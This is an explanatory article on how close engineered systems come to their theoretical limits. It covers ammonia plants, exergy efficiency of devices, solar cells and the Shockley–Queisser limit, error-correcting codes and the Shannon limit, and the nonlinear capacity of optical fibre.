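The Haber–Bosch process combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen under high pressure, in a reaction that releases heat. Most of the energy an ammonia plant uses goes into producing the hydrogen, which most plants make from natural gas and steam.

A plant that makes ammonia from methane, and burns part of the methane with the oxygen in the air that supplies the nitrogen, needs at least about 20.9 gigajoules (GJ) of methane per tonne of ammonia, based on the balanced chemical equation. Changing the raw materials hardly changes the minimum. Making ammonia from water and air takes at least 19.9 GJ of work per tonne.

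By historical estimates, the first plant, which BASF opened at Oppau, Germany, in 1913, used more than 100 GJ per tonne of ammonia, nearly five times the minimum. Plants using natural gas needed roughly 50 GJ by the 1950s and about 40 by the late 1960s. The best plants of the 1990s needed about 28, and the best gas-fed plants today are still near that figure, so they could cut their energy use by at most a factor of about 1.3.

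Most of the large savings came from changes that a plant can make only once, such as replacing coke with natural gas. In the 1960s builders replaced many small piston compressors with a few large rotating ones driven by steam from the plant's own waste heat. Later plants ran at lower pressure and recovered hydrogen that earlier ones had vented.

The remaining losses in ammonia plants are harder to remove. The iron catalyst works too slowly below about 400 °C, although a cooler reaction would convert more of the gas. Only about a fifth of the gas becomes ammonia on each pass, so the plant must recirculate the rest. The furnace that makes the hydrogen also loses work when heat flows across a temperature difference. Larger heat exchangers would reduce that loss, but, as with extra copper in a motor winding, each further saving needs more metal than the last.

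Ammonia plants that split water with electricity use about 10 megawatt-hours (36 GJ) per tonne of ammonia. They are further from their theoretical limit than plants that use natural gas, and could become at most about 1.8 times as efficient.

### How far most devices are from their bounds

Motors, record gas plants and wind turbines are unusually close to their efficiency limits. In *Theoretical efficiency limits in energy conversion devices*, Cullen and Allwood (2010) compared the world's energy-converting equipment with its theoretical bounds. They estimated that its overall efficiency was 11%, and that perfect devices would cut energy demand by almost 90%.

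They measured exergy, the work that a flow of energy could deliver in principle. Electricity counts in full, but heat counts only for its Carnot share. Water at 60 °C in surroundings at 15 °C has a Carnot share of 1 − 288/333, or 13.5%, so a boiler that puts 95% of its fuel's energy into such water scores only about 13%. Cullen, whose thesis covers the same ground in more detail, gives these averages for the whole chain from primary fuel to useful output:

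| Device | Share of the theoretical bound |
|---|---|
| Aircraft engine | 25% |
| Diesel engine | 20% |
| Electric motor | 17% |
| Petrol engine | 12% |
| Gas burner | 12% |
| Lighting | 4% |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 2% |

The figure for motors is low because it includes the losses at the power station and in the pumps and compressors that the motors drive. Across all devices, heat flowing between different temperatures accounted for 41% of the losses, combustion for 30%, and friction for only 5%.

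The world's overall exergy efficiency rose from 12% in 1971 to 16% in 2020, according to *A country-level primary-final-useful (CL-PFU) energy and exergy database* (Brockway, Heun and colleagues, 2024). Individual machines improved faster, but people also bought more air conditioners and other equipment that uses exergy inefficiently, which held down the average.

No engineer expects to save 90%. Cullen and Allwood also tried a rough correction based on finite-time thermodynamics, the field to which Curzon and Ahlborn's model belongs, and it still gave savings of 85%. The later study *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency* rejects that estimate because it leaves out unavoidable physical losses. It models what each device could reach with better materials and design, regardless of cost, which makes its limits practical ceilings:

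| Device | Best available | Practical ceiling | Gain still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel engine, road vehicles | 36.5% | 56–62% | 1.5–1.7 times |
| Jet engine | 41% | 54–58% | 1.3–1.4 times |
| Large ship engine | 55% | 60–66% | 1.1–1.2 times |
| Industrial motor, 10–200 kW | 96.8% | 97.8–98.2% | 1.01 times |

Its estimate of a 25% saving for the United Kingdom is much lower than 90% partly because it leaves out power stations and measures energy instead of exergy. Measured by energy, the best home boilers are 93% efficient, already close to their ceiling of 93–101%. (Efficiency can exceed 100% because the usual heat value of a fuel omits the heat that a boiler recovers by condensing water vapour.) Measured by exergy, the same boilers are only about 15% efficient. A heat pump can close part of the gap that a boiler cannot, typically delivering three times as much heat as the electricity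 it uses.

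## Solar cells and the Shockley–Queisser limit

The sun's surface is about 5,800 K, so an engine that runs on sunlight and rejects heat at room temperature has a Carnot limit of about 95%. Solar cells fall far short of that. A cell with a single light-absorbing material can turn at most about a third of sunlight into electricity, because photons in sunlight vary widely in energy and one material converts only some of them efficiently.

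### The 1961 calculation

A solar cell consists mainly of a semiconductor, a material whose electrons break free only if they receive a certain minimum energy, called the band gap. Physicists measure it in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains by moving through one volt. Silicon has a band gap of 1.12 eV. Photons of violet light carry about 3.1 eV, those of red light about 1.8 eV, and those of infrared light less.

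A photon with less energy than the band gap passes through the material without freeing an electron. A photon with more energy frees one electron, which quickly gives up the excess as heat. A violet photon therefore produces no more electricity in silicon than an infrared photon of 1.12 eV, and nearly two thirds of its energy becomes heat. A material with a wider band gap converts more of the energy of each photon it absorbs but absorbs fewer photons.

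Shockley and Queisser added a third loss, the light that the cell itself emits. In a dark room at a steady temperature, a cell must emit as many photons of each colour as it absorbs from the walls, or it would warm up or cool down by itself, which the second law forbids. Physicists call this principle detailed balance and use it to calculate how much light a cell emits from how well it absorbs light. At room temperature in the dark, a cell with a band gap of 1.34 eV that absorbs every photon above the gap emits about 1,500 such photons per square metre each second, compared with the roughly 2 × 10²¹ it absorbs in full sun.

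The emission becomes important because it grows exponentially with the cell's voltage:

current = q × (photons absorbed − photons emitted in the dark × e^(qV/kT))

Here q is the charge of an electron, V the voltage, k Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature of the cell. At room temperature, every extra 60 millivolts multiplies the emission by ten. Standard test sunlight delivers 1,000 watts per square metre, and a cell with this band gap absorbs enough of it to drive a current of about 350 amperes per square metre:

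| Voltage | Share of freed electrons lost as emitted light | Power, as a share of sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 V | almost 0% | 17.5% |
| 0.90 V | 0.1% | 31.5% |
| 0.99 V | 3% | 33.7% |
| 1.05 V | 29% | 26% |
| 1.08 V | 94% | 2.5% |

The cell's maximum efficiency is 33.7%, reached at 0.99 volts. Few electrons are lost by emitting light at that voltage, but each one leaves the cell with 0.35 eV less than the band gap. About 0.07 eV of this is a Carnot loss, because the Sun's temperature is finite. The other 0.28 eV comes from geometry. Sunlight arrives from a tiny patch of sky, while the cell emits in all directions, a range about 46,000 times as large. This spreading of the light increases entropy, which lowers the voltage.

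The same calculation for other band gaps gives approximately the following split of the energy in sunlight:

| Band gap | Passes through | Excess becomes heat | Voltage shortfall and emitted light | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12 eV (silicon) | 20% | 31% | 16% | 33% |
| 1.34 eV (best) | 30% | 23% | 13% | 34% |
| 1.73 eV | 50% | 12% | 9% | 29% |

pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026) gives the limit as 33.7%, and Engadget's *Solar panel breakthrough could almost double the efficiency of today's panels* (2026) as 33.16%. The difference probably depends on whether the cell has a mirror on its back. Without one it emits from both sides, which doubles the emission, costs 18 millivolts and lowers the limit to about 33.1%.

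### Silicon's lower ceiling

The Shockley–Queisser calculation gives silicon a limit of 33%, within a percentage point of the highest value for any band gap. Silicon's actual limit is about 29.4%, because its electrons also lose energy through Auger recombination, which the calculation leaves out.

A freed electron leaves behind a vacancy, called a hole, which also moves through the material and carries charge. In Auger recombination, an electron falls back into a hole and the pair's energy goes to a third charge carrier, which loses it as heat. Because the process involves three carriers, its rate grows roughly with the cube of their density. This loss is important in silicon because silicon absorbs and emits light only weakly. A cell needs a fairly thick layer of silicon to catch the infrared part of sunlight, and the slow emission of light lets carriers build up until Auger recombination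 dominates. It limits an ideal silicon cell to about 0.76 volts, compared with 0.88 volts if emitting light were the only loss.

In 2013, Armin Richter, Martin Hermle and Stefan Glunz calculated an efficiency limit of 29.43% for a cell of undoped silicon 110 micrometres thick. Later calculations with better data on recombination and absorption have given limits between about 29.4% and 29.6%. Manufacturers also use a limit of about 29.4%. LONGi, a Chinese company that holds most of the current records, says its 28.29% cell reaches 96.2% of the theoretical limit, according to Solarserver's *Photovoltaik* (2026), which implies a limit of 29.4%.

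The 29.4% limit for silicon rests on more assumptions than the 33.7% figure. It uses measured recombination rates and assumes that the cell's surfaces trap light by scattering it at random. Sayak Bhattacharya and Sajeev John simulated a cell only 15 micrometres thick, with a surface pattern about as fine as the wavelength of infrared light, and got an efficiency of 31%. A pattern that fine traps light better than random scattering does, so the cell needs less silicon and has less Auger recombination. No silicon cell built so far has exceeded 29.4%.

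### Stacking two cells

A tandem cell puts a material with a wide band gap on top of one with a narrow band gap. The most common new design puts a perovskite on top of silicon. Perovskites are a family of crystals whose band gap chemists can adjust by changing the ingredients. The perovskite absorbs most of the visible light and lets the infrared through to the silicon. A violet photon absorbed in the perovskite loses about 1.4 eV as heat, compared with 2.0 eV in silicon.

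In most record tandems the two cells are connected in series, so the same current has to flow through both, and the cell that produces less current holds back the other. The ideal top cell therefore takes half the usable photons. Silicon alone could absorb enough sunlight to drive about 438 amperes per square metre, so each cell gets 219. A perovskite with a band gap of about 1.73 eV splits the light in this way. At the best operating point, the arithmetic is roughly:

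- Top cell: 213 amperes × 1.34 volts = 285 watts.
- Silicon cell: 213 amperes × 0.69 volts = 147 watts.
- Together: 432 watts from 1,000 watts of sunlight, or 43%.

This matches the limit of "up to 43 percent" that pv Europe gives for these tandems. Without Auger recombination in the silicon, the limit would be about 45%.

The Shockley–Queisser limit doesn't apply to tandem cells, though news reports often claim that tandems beat it. Forschung und Wissen's *Neue Solarzelle durchbricht physikalische Grenze von Silizium* (2026), for example, announced that a new cell had broken through the physical limit of silicon. That limit still holds for cells that use only silicon, and the new cell also contains perovskite. A tandem's limit comes from the same detailed-balance method, applied to each layer in turn. Each of the two cells in a tandem stays below the limit for its material on its own in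 full sun. The top cell contributes about 28 percentage points, compared with a limit of 29%, and the silicon contributes 15, compared with 33%.

### More layers and concentrated light

Each added layer reduces the energy that becomes heat or passes through, but by less than the one before. In 1980 Alexis De Vos calculated the limits for stacks of ideal cells:

| Number of cells | Ordinary sunlight | Fully concentrated sunlight |
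|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 42% | 55% |
| 3 | 49% | 63% |
| Infinitely many | 68% | 86% |

De Vos treated the Sun as a simple hot body and left out the atmosphere, so his limit for one cell in ordinary sunlight is 30% instead of 33.7%. The atmosphere raises the limit by removing much of the infrared light that a single cell could not use anyway.

A lens that concentrates sunlight makes it reach the cell from a wider range of directions. This reduces the voltage lost because the cell emits light in more directions than sunlight arrives from. Concentrating the light 500 times raises the voltage by about 0.16 volts. At the maximum possible concentration, about 46,000 times, light arrives from every direction in which the cell emits it. Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, reached 47.6% efficiency in 2022 with a four-layer cell under light concentrated 665 times. Such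 cells use only direct sunlight, so they need machinery to follow the Sun, and their materials are expensive.

Narrowing the range of directions in which a solar cell emits light has the same effect as a lens. In 2026, researchers at ICFO, an institute in Barcelona, did this by replacing the transparent front electrode of an organic solar cell with a very thin layer of silver. This turned the cell into an optical cavity that emits less light at wide angles. Engadget reports an improvement of about 0.85 percent. The ICFO team says the approach could in principle bring efficiencies close to 43%. Recovering all of the 0.28 volts lost to geometry would give about the same figure, by adding about 9 percentage points to the 33.7% limit. The limit for a perovskite–silicon tandem is also about 43%, but this is a coincidence.

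BGR's *Scientists Crack Solar Panels' 33% Efficiency Ceiling* treated the ICFO result as a possible end to the Shockley–Queisser limit. The cell's efficiency was far below 33%, and its theoretical limit is higher because it relaxes the 1961 calculation's assumption that a cell emits light in all directions. TechRadar's *Scientists announce solar panel breakthrough* wrongly says that a larger band gap lets a cell absorb more photons, when it reduces the number absorbed.

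### The current records

Martin Green's group at the University of New South Wales publishes the *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables*, which list the best independently measured results. Version 68, the latest edition, came out in 2026. The tables appear every January and July, so the next edition is due in January 2027. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) gives these new entries:

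| Device | Efficiency | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon cell | 28.1% | 140 cm² |
| Silicon module | 26.4% | 1.9 m² |
| Perovskite cell | 28.0% | 0.05 cm² |
| Perovskite module | 19.3% | 0.72 m² |
| Perovskite–silicon tandem cell | 35.2% | 1 cm² |
| Perovskite–silicon tandem cell | 34.3% | 261 cm² |
| Perovskite–silicon tandem module | 31.4% | 0.17 m² |
| Perovskite–silicon tandem module | 29.4% | 1.7 m² |

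A module is a panel of connected cells behind glass. It is less efficient than its best cells because of gaps between the cells, reflection from the glass and resistance in the wiring. LONGi made all the silicon and tandem devices in the table.

How a laboratory measures a cell also affects its reported efficiency. Testers measured the 28.1% cell with a mask over its edges, where it performs worst. Another LONGi cell reached 27.8% without a mask. Green considers unmasked measurements more sensible for comparing different kinds of silicon cell.

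LONGi has since reported higher efficiencies. In July 2026 it presented a tandem cell at 35.5%, certified by the European Solar Test Installation. In September it announced a silicon cell at 28.29%, certified by the Institute for Solar Energy Research Hamelin in Germany, according to PV Tech's *LONGi unveils HIBC solar cell with 28.29% conversion efficiency* (2026), which does not state the cell's area. JinkoSolar, another Chinese manufacturer, claims 35.24% for a tandem cell, according to pv magazine's *JinkoSolar claims 35.24% efficiency for perovskite-silicon tandem solar cell* (2026).

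The efficiency of silicon cells has risen more slowly in recent decades than it did at first. Bell Labs made the first practical cell in 1954, with an efficiency of about 6%, and Green's group reached about 25% in 1999. In the 27 years since, the figure has risen by just over 3 percentage points. Much of that gain came from thin layers that stop electrons recombining at the surfaces and contacts, and from moving all the metal contacts to the back of the cell, where they cast no shadow.

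The tandem record has risen faster, from 33.9% in November 2023 to 35.5% in July 2026, and tandems have more room to improve:

| Device | Efficiency | Limit | Remaining gain factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best silicon cell | 28.29% | 29.4% (silicon) | 1.04 |
| Best silicon cell | 28.29% | 33.7% (any single material) | 1.19 |
| Best tandem cell | 35.5% | 43% (perovskite on silicon) | 1.21 |
| Best large tandem module | 29.4% | 43% (perovskite on silicon) | 1.46 |

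Silicon cells can therefore produce at most about 4% more electricity from the same sunlight. The practical limit is probably lower, since every real cell loses some energy at its contacts. Gaining the second factor, 1.19, would require a different material. Gallium arsenide has a band gap of 1.42 eV, close to the best value, and a 1 cm² cell made from it reached 29.1% efficiency in 2018, but it costs far more than silicon.

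### From records to products

Silicon modules on sale are close to the record efficiencies. PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* (2026) reports that LONGi launched a 25.2%-efficient module in June 2026. That is 1.2 percentage points below the record module. Home panels typically reach 20–23%, according to Engadget.

Tandems lose more efficiency when scaled up from laboratory cells to full-size panels. LONGi's tandems reach 35.2% at 1 cm² and 32.2% at 274 cm², though one slightly smaller than the 274 cm² cell has reached 34.3%. Manufacturers find it hard to deposit a uniform perovskite layer over a large area, and defects in the layer lower the efficiency. The problem is clearer with perovskite alone, because the best perovskite cell is nearly as efficient as the best silicon cell, but a 0.72 m² perovskite module reaches only 19.3%.

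Durability is the larger uncertainty. Manufacturers typically guarantee silicon modules for 25 to 30 years, but moisture, oxygen and heat degrade perovskites faster than silicon. According to Ecoblog's *Celle solari tandem perovskite silicio* (2026), no manufacturer has yet shown with independent long-term data that a commercial tandem lasts as long as a silicon panel.

Light can also damage the perovskite. A top cell needs both iodine and bromine for a wide band gap, and the two tend to separate into different regions under long illumination, which lowers the voltage. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reduced this with an additive that slows bromide clustering while the film forms and changes under light into a molecule that holds the ions in place. Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026) reports that their cell, a perovskite on an organic bottom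 cell, kept 90% of its efficiency after 625 hours of continuous light.

If the lamp was as bright as full sunlight, 625 hours would provide about as much light as a panel receives in four to eight months outdoors, depending on the climate. Over 25 years, a panel would receive 40 to 80 times as much light and also be exposed to rain, frost and daily heating.

Faster ageing could cancel a tandem's advantage. The large tandem module in Version 68 produces 11% more electricity than the best silicon module of the same area. If it lost 2% more of its output each year than the silicon module, the silicon module would produce more after about five and a half years.

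Panel prices have fallen steeply and the world installs more panels each year, but higher efficiency would still be valuable because a more efficient panel needs less land, framing and labour for the same output. Making tandems requires equipment to deposit and seal the extra layers, whereas some manufacturers can convert existing factories to make back-contact silicon cells. PV Tech reports that GCL, a Chinese competitor of LONGi, is doing so. LONGi lost as much as 4.2 billion yuan (about $630 million) in the first half of 2026 and, according to Ecoblog, has not published a precise timetable for selling tandems.

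## Error-correcting codes and the Shannon limit

The best silicon solar cell could still improve by about 4%. Error-correcting codes have come closer to their limit. In simulation, the best one needs only about 1% more signal power than the theoretical minimum.

An error-correcting code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors caused by noise. The simplest code sends every bit three times, and the receiver takes a majority vote. On a link that flips 11% of its bits at random, this cuts the error rate to 3.4%, but data moves at a third of the speed. More repetition removes more errors, but the data rate falls towards zero.

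Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, proved that some code can make errors as rare as the user likes at any data rate below a link's channel capacity, so reducing errors does not require sending data ever more slowly. Above that capacity, no code can make errors arbitrarily rare.

The link that flips 11% of its bits has a capacity of half a bit of data per bit sent. To see why, suppose the sender transmits blocks of n bits. Noise will probably turn a given block into one of about 2^(n/2) patterns, out of the 2^n that exist. The receiver can tell two blocks apart only if their sets of likely patterns don't overlap, so there is room for about 2^n ÷ 2^(n/2) = 2^(n/2) different messages, and each block can carry about n/2 bits of data.

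For a radio or wire link with noise spread evenly over all frequencies, Shannon's formula is

C = B × log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the capacity in bits per second, and B is the bandwidth in hertz, the width of the frequency band the link uses. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the signal's average power at the receiver divided by the noise power there. The formula assumes that the noise doesn't depend on the signal. That assumption fails in glass fibre, where noise grows with signal power.

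Take a 20-megahertz channel, a common width in Wi-Fi, with a signal 100 times as strong as the noise (20 dB):

| Link | Bandwidth | SNR | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 MHz | 100 | 133 Mbit/s |
| Twice the power | 20 MHz | 200 | 153 Mbit/s |
| Twice the bandwidth, same power | 40 MHz | 50 | 227 Mbit/s |

Doubling the bandwidth raises the capacity by 70%, even though it lets in twice as much noise and so halves the SNR. Doubling the power raises the capacity by only 15%.

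### The least energy per bit

The signal power equals the energy received per bit of data, E, times the data rate R. The noise power equals the noise density N₀ (the noise power in each hertz) times the bandwidth. If η stands for R ÷ B, the bits per second carried in each hertz, then

SNR = η × E/N₀

Since η can't exceed log₂(1 + SNR), every reliable code must satisfy

E/N₀ ≥ (2^η − 1) ÷ η

| Bits per second per hertz (η) | Least E/N₀ | In decibels |
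|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.5 | 10.2 dB |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.76 dB |
| 1 | 1 | 0 dB |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | −0.82 dB |
| approaching 0 | 0.693 | −1.59 dB |

Sending the data more slowly in the same bandwidth, or spreading it over more bandwidth, therefore saves energy on each bit, but only down to a limit. For very small η, 2^η − 1 is almost exactly η × ln 2, so as η shrinks, the least energy per bit falls toward ln 2 times the noise density, or −1.59 dB. A code that worked with less energy than this would carry data faster than the channel's capacity.

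If the noise comes only from heat, N₀ equals kT, and the minimum energy per bit is kT ln 2, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The Landauer limit on erasing a bit has the same formula. Shannon's bound applies only to the energy that reaches the receiver, which is usually a tiny fraction of what the transmitter sends.

Without a code, a simple two-level signal needs 9.6 dB to limit errors to one bit in 100,000, according to Costello and Forney's history of the field, *Channel Coding* (2006). That is 11.2 dB above the −1.59 dB bound, or 13 times the energy.

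### How a code gets close to capacity

The fraction of bits flipped by noise is more predictable in longer blocks. If a link flips 11% of its bits, a block of 100 bits has 11 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 3. A block of 10,000 bits has 1,100, with a standard deviation of 31. A code for the short block needs enough extra bits to correct an unlucky block with 50% more errors than average, while a code for the long block needs a margin of only a few percent.

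Shannon's proof used long codes chosen at random. In 1955 Peter Elias, an information theorist, showed that almost all such codes are good, but they are hard to decode. The obvious method compares the received block with every block the sender could have sent, and for a 1,000-bit message there are about 10³⁰¹ of those. Engineers needed codes that behaved like random ones but had enough structure to decode with little computation.

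Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes meet this need with many checks that each cover a few of the block's bits. The encoder chooses the extra bits so that every check covers an even number of 1s. "Low-density" means that the number of links between bits and checks grows only in proportion to the length of the block. The decoder starts with the probability that each bit is a 1, based on the strength of the received signal. Costello and Forney estimate that rounding these probabilities to 0s and 1s first would lose 2 to 3 dB.

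Suppose the sender transmitted a 0 as bit A, but noise has made it look 60% likely to be a 1. Bit A belongs to two checks:

- Check 1 also covers three bits that are 95%, 5% and 90% likely to be 1s.
- Check 2 also covers three bits that are 10%, 5% and 10% likely to be 1s.

A check has to come out even, so A is a 1 only if the other three bits contain an odd number of 1s. If those bits have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance of this is

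½ × [1 − (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂)(1 − 2p₃)]

which is 17.6% for check 1 and 21.2% for check 2. The decoder then multiplies the odds from the signal and the two checks:

(0.60/0.40) × (0.176/0.824) × (0.212/0.788) = 0.086

Odds of 0.086 are a probability of 8%, so the decoder now treats A as a 0, which is correct.

The decoder does this for every bit, then repeats it with the improved probabilities until every check comes out even. When it uses A to estimate the other bits in check 1, it leaves out check 1's contribution to avoid counting the same evidence twice, so A enters at 29% instead of 8%.

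### From Pioneer to turbo codes

Space missions were the first to use powerful codes because a spacecraft has little power but plenty of bandwidth, and the decoder is on Earth, where it can be as large as a room.

| Code | Year | Gap to the Shannon limit | Remaining gain factor | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer 9 | 1968 | 1.9 dB | 1.5 | 1 in 200 |
| Mariner | 1969 | 4.0 dB | 2.5 | 1 in 200 |
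| NASA standard | 1970s | 2.5 dB | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Galileo | about 1992 | about 2 dB | 1.6 | 1 in 5 million |
| Turbo code | 1993 | 0.7 dB | 1.17 | 1 in 100,000 |
| LDPC code, simulated | 2001 | 0.04 dB | 1.01 | 1 in 1 million |

The gaps for Pioneer, Mariner and Galileo follow from the energy savings that Costello and Forney report, and each gap is measured at the code's own value of η. Pioneer's gap looks small partly because the mission tolerated many errors and a minicomputer had to decode only 512 bits a second. Mariner's code turned every 6 bits of data into a very short block of 32 bits. The NASA standard put one code inside another so that the outer code could correct the bursts of errors that the inner decoder left. When Galileo's main antenna failed to open on the way to Jupiter, engineers reprogrammed the spacecraft with a stronger code to make up part of the lost signal.

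In 1971, when codes were still several decibels from the Shannon limit, a speaker at a workshop in Florida said that coding was dead. Costello and Forney think he was right only about the algebraic codes that then dominated research. Those codes maximised the number of errors a decoder was certain to correct, but that turned out not to be the way to reach capacity. Computing was also about to become far cheaper. At the same workshop Irwin Jacobs, who had co-founded a coding company, held up an integrated circuit and called it the future of coding.

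Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima introduced turbo codes in 1993 in *Near Shannon Limit Error-Correcting Coding and Decoding*. Their encoder applies a simple code to 65,536 bits, then applies an identical code to the same bits in a scrambled order. The receiver has a decoder for each code, and the two decoders exchange estimates 18 times, each leaving out information the other already has. The result was 0.7 dB from the Shannon limit. Some researchers assumed it contained a 3 dB mistake, but other laboratories confirmed it within a year.

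Robert Gallager had worked out LDPC codes and a similar repeated decoding method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by 1963. Computers were then too slow for them, and the field largely forgot them for more than 30 years. Several researchers rediscovered LDPC codes after turbo codes appeared. The early versions weren't always better than turbo codes. At a block length of 10,000 bits, Richardson and Urbanke (2001) put the energy needed by an LDPC code at about 1.4 dB, compared with 0.8 dB for a turbo code of similar complexity.

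The codes improved when designers let some bits take part in many more checks than others. The decoder settles the well-connected bits first, which helps it settle the rest. In *On the design of low-density parity-check codes*, Chung, Forney and colleagues (2001) used this to design a code with a threshold 0.0045 dB from the limit. The threshold is the highest noise level the code could withstand with endlessly long blocks and unlimited decoding, so no real decoder reaches it. In simulations with blocks of 10 million bits, they came within 0.04 dB of the limit using a somewhat simpler code. They measured both gaps from the limit for two-level signals, which the 1993 turbo code misses by 0.5 dB.

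### Polar codes and today's standards

Turbo codes and most LDPC codes came close to capacity in simulations, but there was no proof that they would reach it. *Channel polarization* (Arıkan, 2008) proved that a new family, polar codes, reaches capacity on any memoryless link that has two possible inputs and treats them symmetrically. The computation needed to encode and decode a block of N bits grows only as N × log N.

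Polar codes make some positions in a block more reliable and others less so. Suppose a link loses half of its bits and the receiver knows which are missing. To send two bits, u and v, the sender transmits their sum (0 if they are equal, 1 if not) and then v. The receiver can work out u only if both transmissions arrive, so it fails to recover u 75% of the time. Once it knows u, it can get v from either transmission, so it fails to recover v only 25% of the time. Repeating the process with pairs of pairs gives four positions with failure rates of 94%, 56%, 44% and 6%. After many rounds, almost every position is either nearly perfect or nearly useless, and the share of nearly perfect ones approaches the link's capacity. The sender puts data in those and fixed, known bits in the rest.

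For mobile networks, *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (Rowshan, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) lists convolutional codes (the type used on Pioneer) for 2G, convolutional and turbo codes for 3G and 4G, and LDPC and polar codes for 5G. In 5G, LDPC codes protect the data and polar codes protect the short control messages. Wi-Fi has included LDPC codes since the 802.11n standard of 2009, and the DVB-S2 standard for satellite television also uses them. Deep-space missions can use turbo or LDPC codes.

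### The penalty for short messages

Capacity is a promise about endlessly long blocks. Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2010), in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*, calculated how much of it a short block must give up. The highest rate possible with a block of n symbols and an error probability ε is approximately

C − √(V/n) × Q⁻¹(ε)

C is the capacity per symbol, and V, the dispersion, measures how much the noise varies from one symbol to the next. Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed variable exceeds with probability ε. For one failure in 100,000, it is 4.26.

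TU Berlin's *The Normal Approximation* gives the example of a 200-symbol block on a link with a capacity of 1.16 bits per symbol and a dispersion of 1.0. The best possible code carries 0.86 bits per symbol, or 74% of capacity. The gap to capacity shrinks only with the square root of the block length, so the same formula gives 92% for 2,000 symbols and 97% for 20,000.

The sender could instead compensate for the short block by using about 2.2 dB more power, which is much larger than the gap between good long codes and the Shannon limit. A short control message sent 2 dB above that limit may therefore already use a nearly optimal code.

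### Why real links stop short

Long blocks also take time to fill. A codeword of 10 million bits, half of them data, holds almost seven minutes of speech at 12.2 kilobits per second, a common rate for mobile calls. Even at a gigabit per second, the codeword takes 5 milliseconds to fill, while 5G aims for delays below 1 millisecond. The longest 5G data blocks hold 8,448 bits.

Codes that come closer to the limit need more computation. The 1994 standard for telephone modems, V.34, offered three versions of its code. The basic one saved about 4.0 dB. The second took four times as much decoding work to save another 0.3 dB, and the third took four times as much work as the second to save a further 0.15 dB. On a battery-powered device with a short link, the better decoder can easily use more energy than the transmitter saves.

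Mobile networks avoid wasting power by letting some blocks, often about one in ten, fail at the first attempt and then sending extra redundancy for those blocks only. Rowshan and colleagues trace this method to the later versions of 2G. Each failure adds delay, so links that need very quick and reliable delivery can't rely on the method as much.

When a link sends many bits per symbol, designers usually arrange the possible signals in a square grid, which is easy to build but needs up to 1.53 dB more power than the ideal arrangement. No error-correcting code can recover this loss. The V.34 modem standard recovered about 0.8 dB of it by using the outer points of its grid less often.

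### More bandwidth and more antennas

By 2006, Costello and Forney judged that coding for ordinary noisy links had "certainly reached the point of diminishing returns". If a phone network's code is 1 dB short of the Shannon limit, a perfect code would raise its data rate by at most 26%, and by only about 12% when the signal is four times as strong as the noise.

Once telephone modems neared the Shannon limit, engineers raised the limit by changing the channel. A good analogue line, with about 3,400 hertz of bandwidth and an SNR of perhaps 3,000, has a capacity of about 40 kilobits per second, and the V.34 standard eventually reached 33.6. Its successors delivered up to 56 by sending downloads digitally as far as the local exchange, which avoided the noise from one analogue-to-digital conversion. Broadband then used the same copper wires at frequencies far above the narrow band reserved for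 speech.

Mobile data grew in a similar way. Rowshan and colleagues give these peak download speeds:

| Generation | Peak speed | Widest channel | Parallel streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2G (GSM) | 14.4 kbit/s | 0.2 MHz | 1 |
| 3G (UMTS) | 2 Mbit/s | 5 MHz | 1 |
| 4G (LTE-Advanced) | 3 Gbit/s | 100 MHz | 8 |
| 5G | 20 Gbit/s | 400 MHz per carrier | 8 |

Peak speed rose 1,500-fold between 3G and 4G, though both used turbo codes for data. Twenty times the bandwidth and eight parallel streams account for a factor of 160. Most of the remaining factor of 9 came from packing more bits into each symbol, which works only where the signal is strong, and from using less of the signal for redundancy.

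Parallel streams need several antennas at each end. Walls and other objects reflect the signal, so each receiving antenna picks up a different mixture of what the transmitting antennas sent, and the receiver can separate the streams much as one solves simultaneous equations. In the ideal case, four antennas at each end would raise the 133 Mbit/s of the 20-megahertz channel to 533 Mbit/s with no more transmitted power. The transmitter splits its power four ways, but the four receiving antennas collect four times as much energy, which offsets the split. Shannon's limit still holds for each stream.

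In open country with a clear line of sight, the mixtures can be so alike that the receiver can't separate them. Phones also have little room for antennas. 5G's wide channels are mostly above 24 gigahertz, where walls block much of the signal and each base station covers a smaller area.

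## The capacity of optical fibre

More signal power always raises the capacity of a radio link, if only slightly. In a glass fibre, more power helps up to a point and then makes the signal worse, because strong light changes the glass it travels through. Engineers call the resulting ceiling the nonlinear Shannon limit. Commercial links now run close to it, but nobody has proved that it is the true capacity of fibre.

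A long-distance fibre carries dozens of laser beams at slightly different wavelengths, each a separate data channel. Ordinary fibre loses about 0.2 dB of light per kilometre, so only about one fortieth is left after 80 km. Operators therefore place an amplifier roughly every 80 km to restore the light. Each amplifier also adds some random light, and this noise builds up along the route.

### Why more power stops helping

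The refractive index of a material is the factor by which it slows light. In glass it rises slightly with the intensity of the light:

n = n₀ + n₂ × I

Here n₀ is the ordinary index, I is the intensity, and n₂ is a very small constant. This dependence of the index on intensity is called the Kerr effect. It is weak but accumulates over long distances. On a 2,000 km link with 88 channels of 0.83 milliwatts each, it delays the light by roughly 40 radians of phase, or more than six full wavelengths.

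The receiver could subtract a constant delay, but this delay varies with the light's intensity, which varies with the data. This matters because modern systems encode data partly in the phase of the light, and each channel's phase shifts with its own intensity and that of its neighbours. Channels can also mix to produce light at new wavelengths, some of which lands on other channels. Geoff Bennett of the equipment maker Infinera compares the effect to music that distorts when the volume is too high (Bennett (2022), in *Optical Fiber Capacity*).

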